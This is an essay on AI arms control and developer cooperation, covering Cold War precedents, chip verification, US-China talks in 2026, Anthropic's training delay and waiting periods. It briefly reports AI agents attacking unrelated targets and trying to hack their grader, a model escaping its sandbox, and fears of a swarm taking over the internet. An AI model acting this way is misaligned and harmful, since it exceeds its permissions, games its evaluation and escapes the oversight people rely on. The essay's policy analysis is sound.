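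An AI agreement could fail the same way. If the United States offered to limit or share its best models only after China had opened its data centers, China would have to give up its secrets and hope the United States kept its word. If the United States went first, it would lose its lead before it knew what China was doing.

### Cold War measures that worked

Later agreements required much less. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had his final offer read over the radio to save time. In 1963 the two governments set up a hotline, at first a pair of teleprinter links. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* off the coast of Egypt, President Johnson used the hotline to explain why American aircraft were heading toward the area.

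A hotline lets a government correct a dangerous guess about what its rival is doing. This can keep the peace in an assurance game, where each side prefers not to attack if it expects the other to hold back. It can't do so in a prisoner's dilemma, because there each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, and a hotline doesn't change what either would gain.

The superpowers also reduced the danger of false alarms by notifying each other of missile tests. They agreed in 1971 to give notice of some launches, and in 1988 extended this to all tests of long-range ballistic missiles. In the earlier example of a warning system that gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, suppose notices eliminate half of the false alarms. There would be fewer alarms, but each would be more convincing. In a severe crisis, the chance that an alarm meant a real attack would rise from 91 to 95 per cent.

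A notice also has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket after notifying Russia, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before they saw that it was heading away from Russia.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty reduced the advantage of striking first. It limited each superpower to two missile defense sites with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. A hundred interceptors around one site could not protect a whole country, so a state that struck first still had to expect retaliation.

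Satellites could check most of the limits in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, since missile defenses needed enormous radars that took years to build. In 1983 American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty, well before it could be used. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and agreed to tear the radar down. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, after giving six months' notice.

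These measures lasted partly because neither superpower had to give up its ability to retaliate. If one side cheated, the other would usually have time to respond. The Baruch Plan required much more trust, because if one state cheated, another could have been left without a bomb or a way to get one quickly.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that arms control is rare because the monitoring needed to assure a rival that a state is complying may also help the rival attack. They find this problem in the superpowers' rivalry, in the arms races between the world wars, and in Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had good reason to worry, since American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in the 1990s to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces, and the United States bombed some of those forces' buildings in December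 1998.

Two states may both sincerely want limits and still reject every inspection plan that could enforce them, because the inspections would do more harm than the treaty is worth. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 to each side, and inspectors must see half of a country's facilities to deter cheating. If seeing everything would do the country 6 of harm, seeing half does 3, and the country gains from the treaty. If seeing everything would do 30 of harm, seeing half does 15, and the country is better off without a treaty.

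The harm inspections do depends on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, look at whether outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely a technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces. If military versions look different, as with many ships and aircraft, a rival can count them from a distance. Military and civilian nuclear plants are harder to tell apart from outside, but they belong to a small, separate industry, so inspectors can visit them without learning much about a country's other forces.

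AI has neither advantage, so inspections would expose commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control. They think an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would fail for this reason, even if relations between the great powers improved.

One proposal is to make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Rocketry offers a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers used similar rockets and launch sites for satellites and nuclear missiles. They later put their missiles in hardened underground silos, mainly to protect them, while space rockets stayed above ground, which made the two much easier to tell apart. Leading states and companies could form a "cartel" that required military AI to run on distinctive chips, use separate networks or carry a digital watermark. Countries that refused to follow the rules would lose access to the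 members' military AI.

However, a watermark identifies only the systems whose owners want to be honest. A government that wanted to hide a military model could leave it out, and inspectors would again have to search civilian systems. The cartel would also not slow the development of a civilian model powerful enough to frighten a rival by itself. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their idea depends on AGI giving no country a massive first-mover advantage, and on cheaters being unable to keep a large secret lead for long. The cartel is therefore least likely to work when countries have the most reason to strike first.

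### Checking chips and training runs

Computing power is easier to inspect than models, because chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. An agreement might require states to register their advanced chips and report any training run above a certain size. Inspectors would need to confirm that owners were using the registered chips as reported and that no large collections of unregistered chips existed.

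Random checks could provide much of the verification needed at registered sites. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, which inspectors could compare with the owner's records. If 1 per cent of the chips were taking part in a forbidden run, checking 300 chosen at random would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, however many chips there were. Inspectors would not have to read most of the owner's code or data, but they would still need a way to check that the owner hadn't tampered with the snapshots.

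Finding secret chips is harder. If a country had five million advanced chips and 2 per cent of them were missing from the register, 100,000 would be unaccounted for, enough for a very large project. Monitoring chip factories would help account for new chips but not those already sold or smuggled. Inspectors would also have to watch for countries that split a large run into smaller ones below the reporting limit.

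A fixed limit on computing power would also weaken as training methods improved. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, after three years a permitted run could produce what had once required a run eight times as large. States would have to keep lowering the limit and agree each time on how much methods had improved, which is one of the things developers most want to keep secret.

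Chips could eventually enforce some rules. Patell and Guest discuss hardware that would prevent a chip from training certain kinds of models, but cite an estimate that developing this hardware could take several years. That may be too long for governments that expect AGI in 2027 or 2028.

The problem Coe and Vaynman describe remains even if inspectors see only chips. A rival could use a complete register to find and sabotage every important data center. If a state hid some sites to protect them, inspectors could no longer confirm that it was obeying the limit. Random visits at short notice could reveal less than a full list, but the state would have to let inspectors go almost anywhere. The states most afraid of an attack therefore have the most reason both to want limits on their rivals and to refuse inspections at home.

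### Sharing the project or its benefits

States can also reduce the temptation to race or attack by making losing less harmful. In Abraham and colleagues' example, the winner of an AGI race gets 100 and the loser 20, and when the danger from haste lowers each country's payoff by 10, both race. If the winner had to give the loser 25, the payoffs would be 75 and 45. The gain from racing while the other country held back would then fall from 24 to 9, less than the 10 lost to the danger, so both could hold back if each trusted the other to do the same.

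The winner could still stop paying, as with a windfall clause, and money is poor compensation for lost independence. A joint project would instead divide control before anyone had won. The partners could place its computers in several countries and require each country's permission to run the most powerful models. This resembles the 1946 plan to distribute nuclear plants, but copying a model is easier than moving a plant. One partner could steal the files, or use what its researchers had learned to start a faster project at home. The partners would also still need inspections to make sure that none of them had a secret project.

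British scientists worked with the Americans on the Manhattan Project under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full cooperation after the war. Congress, most of whose members didn't know about these agreements, ended the cooperation with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. If close allies could not keep such a promise for two years, rivals would have good reason to want more than a written agreement.

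Mueller suggests that a multinational project might reassure China even if it left China out, provided the United States' partners could restrain it. To do so, the partners would need real control over the computers or the models. Otherwise, China might see the project as a larger coalition against it.

### Where the United States and China stand

By late 2026 the United States and China had begun to talk about AI but had not agreed to limit it. On September 20 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). He wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers. American officials kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

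Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ mainly in wording. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, and the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the White House's term does not mean that the countries agreed to discuss limits on systems far more capable than people. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the visit, Xi said the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI.

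In early November Trump told reporters he did not mind guardrails on AI, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 11 Bessent said the Americans would make superintelligence a priority at the coming Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and hoped to discuss the incident channel and standards for testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

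Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that they would draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to set minimum guardrails for AI safety, and added that Trump had discussed superintelligence with Xi but did not define it. Because nobody has described the guardrails, they can't yet change what either side expects to gain by racing.

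The same day, Trump rejected global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions allow for a deal between the two countries, since Trump's objection was to worldwide regulation. But in September he also resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that this would help China catch up. An agreement limiting both countries equally could answer that objection only if he believed China would comply.

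Some people close to China's leadership are now writing about dangers that would threaten both countries. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. If Chinese leaders share this view, they have a reason to want restraint even if they expect to win the race. But an essay is weaker evidence of their views than a policy, and China has good reason to call for caution while it is behind.

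Chips remain the most obvious source of conflict. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected this to test the improvement in relations. In line with Mueller's advice about actions, a Chinese official deciding whether to believe American assurances might reasonably give the restrictions more weight than the friendly words.

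The incident channel is the most practical result so far, and it resembles the hotline and the launch notices more than the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI system for a deliberate cyberattack. It would not show how capable either country's models were or reduce the advantage of having the best. A warning could also reveal a weakness in a country's systems, so governments may be slow to send one when it is most needed.

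Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) noted that Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in December. They could make the channel more useful by naming the officials who would answer it and choosing incidents that each side would always report.

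## Cooperation among AI developers

AI developers should find it easier to cooperate than states do. They cannot lawfully attack one another, so none has to fear a disarming strike. They can also sign contracts that courts will enforce, which states in the model of preventive war cannot do. For example, two developers could agree to test their models for a month before using them and each put up a deposit, which a developer would lose if it broke the agreement.

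A company goes first by releasing a model early or by using it early in its own research. Rivals may not notice the internal use for months.

The race between AI companies also affects the danger of war. If Chinese officials see American companies as an arm of the state, faster work at those companies gives them more reason to think a shift in power is near. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that describes both companies and countries as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

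### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any other project that came close to building AGI first, provided that project shared its values and took safety seriously. As an example of when this would apply, the charter gave a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

If rivals believed this promise, a careful leader would have one less competitor close behind it and could take more time over safety. But OpenAI would decide which projects deserved its help, and a company that thinks it is the safest developer, as in Tan's "saviour premium", can easily conclude that its rivals don't qualify. The charter's promise also works best when one project is clearly ahead, because in a close race several companies might meet the two-year test at once. All the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*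 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

AI companies publish safety policies describing the safeguards they will put in place before training or releasing a model with dangerous abilities, and some of these commitments depend on what competitors do. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection, reasoning that it would then be adding little to the risk. OpenAI reserved a similar right in 2025, but said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that some safeguards lose much of their value unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption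 might depend on whether others adopted them too.

A commitment to keep safeguards only while rivals keep theirs can reassure those rivals if they are in an assurance game, because each knows that dropping its safeguards would gain it little once the others followed. It can also spread carelessness. If each of five rivals has an independent 10 per cent chance of dropping an important safeguard in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 41 per cent, and one may be enough to release all the others from their commitments.

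A company may also wrongly believe that a rival has cut corners. Anthropic's reasoning in 2024 was also close to the cancellation in Tan's model, since Anthropic assumed that the rival was dangerous. OpenAI's conditions are better because they slow the decision down and make it public. They would reassure rivals more if an independent evaluator had to confirm the other company's lapse first.

Companies can also rewrite these policies at any time. OpenAI published a new safety framework on November 18, 2026, according to 凤凰网. A rival that relies on a clause today cannot be sure it will still apply when needed.

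### What Anthropic delayed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive set out a plan for slowing the whole industry (Amodei, September 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei thought a more capable swarm that was no better aligned might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months.

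Under his three-step plan, each developer would give independent evaluators roughly the access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

On November 30, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's files from theft and to improve the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and the company would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic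 CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Anthropic continued its other research. It also began an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve later models' capabilities.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and that limit how fast AI-driven research and frontier AI advance. He suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and that a government agency be able to extend the wait. Under his proposal, the government could also block training or internal use that put the public at unacceptable risk. But he calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states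 to build powerful AI first.

### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project estimates, using its computer model of AI progress, that Anthropic's training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and adds that it is probably slightly too low.

Postponing a training run by six weeks can set Anthropic back by only a few days, because its researchers keep working with the models they already have and can apply what they learn once the run starts. The company mainly loses the extra help that the new model would have given. As a rough illustration, if that model would have made research 6 per cent faster, six weeks without it would set the company back about two and a half days.

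A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. The table shows the delays that the same forecasting model gives if companies keep up the waiting period throughout the acceleration:

| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
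| 60 days | about 2 months later | at least about 3.5 months later | 126 days later |

The first two columns of delays are Lifland's medians, although he gives a single range, 3.5 to 5 months, for waits of 60 to 90 days. The last column comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They explain the modest effect much as Lifland does: research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Their results don't independently confirm Lifland's, because both sets of estimates depend on the same model. Lifland also stresses that his figures are very uncertain.

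These estimates are a serious problem for Amodei's larger argument. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, but a delay of 126 days is only about a third of a year. Lifland thinks even a year or two would be too short, because he doubts that researchers are that close to knowing how to align superintelligence. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement.

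The estimate of two to three days is a poor measure of the delay's value for security, which was the purpose Amodei gave for it. Six weeks of security work could be very valuable if it stopped someone from stealing the model. The delay could also hurt Anthropic badly in the market, because six weeks is half its lead if it is three months ahead of its nearest American rival. Anthropic can therefore give up much of its advantage while hardly changing when the industry reaches dangerous capabilities, which is similar to what happens in Gan's model when a single lab shows restraint.

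Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be egregious and that someone would expose it. Embedded evaluators could settle the question by reporting what the company had planned before the delay and how it used its computers during it.

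### How other developers responded

The heads of several rival companies endorsed the September essay almost immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give evaluators the same kind of access, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, also lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July, Hassabis had already proposed a standards body to test frontier models. No one from Meta or a Chinese developer was among these early supporters.

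Agreeing with an essay is easy, but OpenAI had also slowed some of its own work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI itself describes a pause in September, also after an escape, "at a real competitive cost". A company has its own reasons to stop after such an accident, so these pauses are weaker evidence than Anthropic's that a developer will hold back before anything goes wrong.

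Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Those details would determine whether the agreement changed a competitor's incentives.

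### Should a careful developer lead?

Amodei bases his case for staying in the race on what he calls the "Race to the Top". By this he means that a successful company shows careful practices are possible, and rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. He says he does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in that practice.

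Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as to better safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. The case for leading is weaker than the case for taking part, since Amodei concedes that a company can influence others from second place.

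A commenter on StanislavKrym's post makes a blunter argument for staying in the race. If AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic builds it and 60 per cent when another company does, stopping alone looks like a mistake. But this comparison leaves out Anthropic's effect on its rivals. If its presence makes everyone hurry and lowers both chances by ten percentage points, then taking part and winning half the time gives an overall chance of 60 per cent, the same as staying out. Anthropic would need a better-than-even chance of winning to improve the odds. A smaller effect on its rivals' speed, or a larger effect on their safety practices, would favor taking part.

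Some critics don't think the leader should influence the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Trent calls the proposed slowdown a moat, meaning a barrier that protects a company from competitors. A common limit could preserve the leader's advantage, but the objection applies less to Anthropic's own delay, which gives rivals a chance to catch up.

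Staff at these companies face the same question. *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both it and OpenAI of racing. In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Leaving deprives a company of talent and of the reputation that careful researchers give it, but it may also leave the important decisions to people who worry less. Amodei's account of recruiting gives some support to Bengio's call. If a few candidates can change a company's practices by choosing a competitor, many people refusing to work for any of these companies might do more, provided that too many left for the companies to replace.

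### Competition law

An agreement among AI developers to slow down could be illegal. US law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to limit how good their products can be could count as one. Companies have an advantage over states because courts can enforce their contracts, but this advantage is weaker here because a court will not enforce a contract that breaks competition law.

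Good intentions are not a reliable defense against antitrust charges. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule against competitive bidding among engineers, who had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research program to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. Unlike the carmakers' alleged agreement, an AI agreement would be meant to improve safety, but officials would have to determine whether competitors were slowing down for that reason or to avoid the expense of competing.

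Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let developers discuss safety. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not join them. Europe cannot offer such a waiver because, as Constantin explains, the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. Since then, the only informal protection it has written for standards agreed among competitors covers sustainability. A company must therefore judge for itself whether an agreement is lawful, and may learn years later that it judged wrongly.

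Some kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk, such as publishing safety research or adopting standards from an independent body like the one Hassabis proposed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that each company adopt the same limits on its own. That may look less like a cartel than a signed agreement would, though regulators could still object if the companies had coordinated their announcements. A limit set by law would avoid most of this risk because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

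### Checking one another

Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that rivals can slow down more safely if each learns quickly what the others are doing. Evaluators embedded in a company could confirm that it was keeping a promise without giving its competitors the details of its research. Anthropic's embedded evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Amodei compares them to the bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

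A waiting period needs a record of when each model was ready. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact files, and use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed. The auditor doesn't need a copy of the model, and the hash no longer matches if the developer changes the files. But a hash can't show which models the staff are using, so someone would still have to inspect the developer's computers and records.

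Pachocki proposed basing the common limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model predicts each word about as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. He published OpenAI's results going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included Anthropic's curve for pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity.

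Companies rarely share such figures, and the exchange shows that one developer's openness can prompt another's. Sharing may not slow them down, though, because a company that learns it has fallen behind may speed up.

Kaplan notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A developer could therefore obey a limit on perplexity and still make its models much more capable. Pachocki acknowledged that comparing different companies' results is hard, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argue that companies could also manipulate their results. Their example is a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If one word in 100 contains a Z, and the model gives each of those words a probability of one in a million instead of one in ten, its perplexity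 would rise by about 12 per cent, although the model might be nearly as useful.

Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be good as part of a larger scheme. One alternative is to cap the share of computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge such caps about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period matters more as AI does more of the research.

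### Agreements without governments

Companies can probably keep some agreements on their own. Giving evaluators access burdens a developer much less than slowing down would, and outsiders would notice if the access ended. Firm limits on capability are harder to keep, because a company may gain the most from breaking them when AI is close to automating its own development. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had discussed, and stresses how hard it will be to get every frontier developer to agree.

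A contract would help only if every serious competitor signed it and the penalty came in time. A lawsuit can take years, while the wait lasts only 14 days. Mowshowitz and Amodei both want to keep developers liable for the harm they cause, but neither thinks liability is enough. A government could impose the same evaluators and waiting periods on every company in its territory, including new ones that had made no promises.

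It could not require them of companies in China. Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Americans worked at half speed and the Chinese did not slow down, a nine-month lead would be gone in 18 months, and the Americans would have delayed their progress by nine months. Chinese developers might slow down somewhat too, since they learn from American models, but a delay of a year or two would probably need the Chinese government's agreement.

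If American companies slowed down, China would have more time to adapt, which should reduce its fear of a sudden shift in power. But Amodei's plan also keeps the export controls on chips, and he says openly that authoritarian states must not be first. Chinese officials could reasonably read this as a plan to make American AI safer while keeping China behind.
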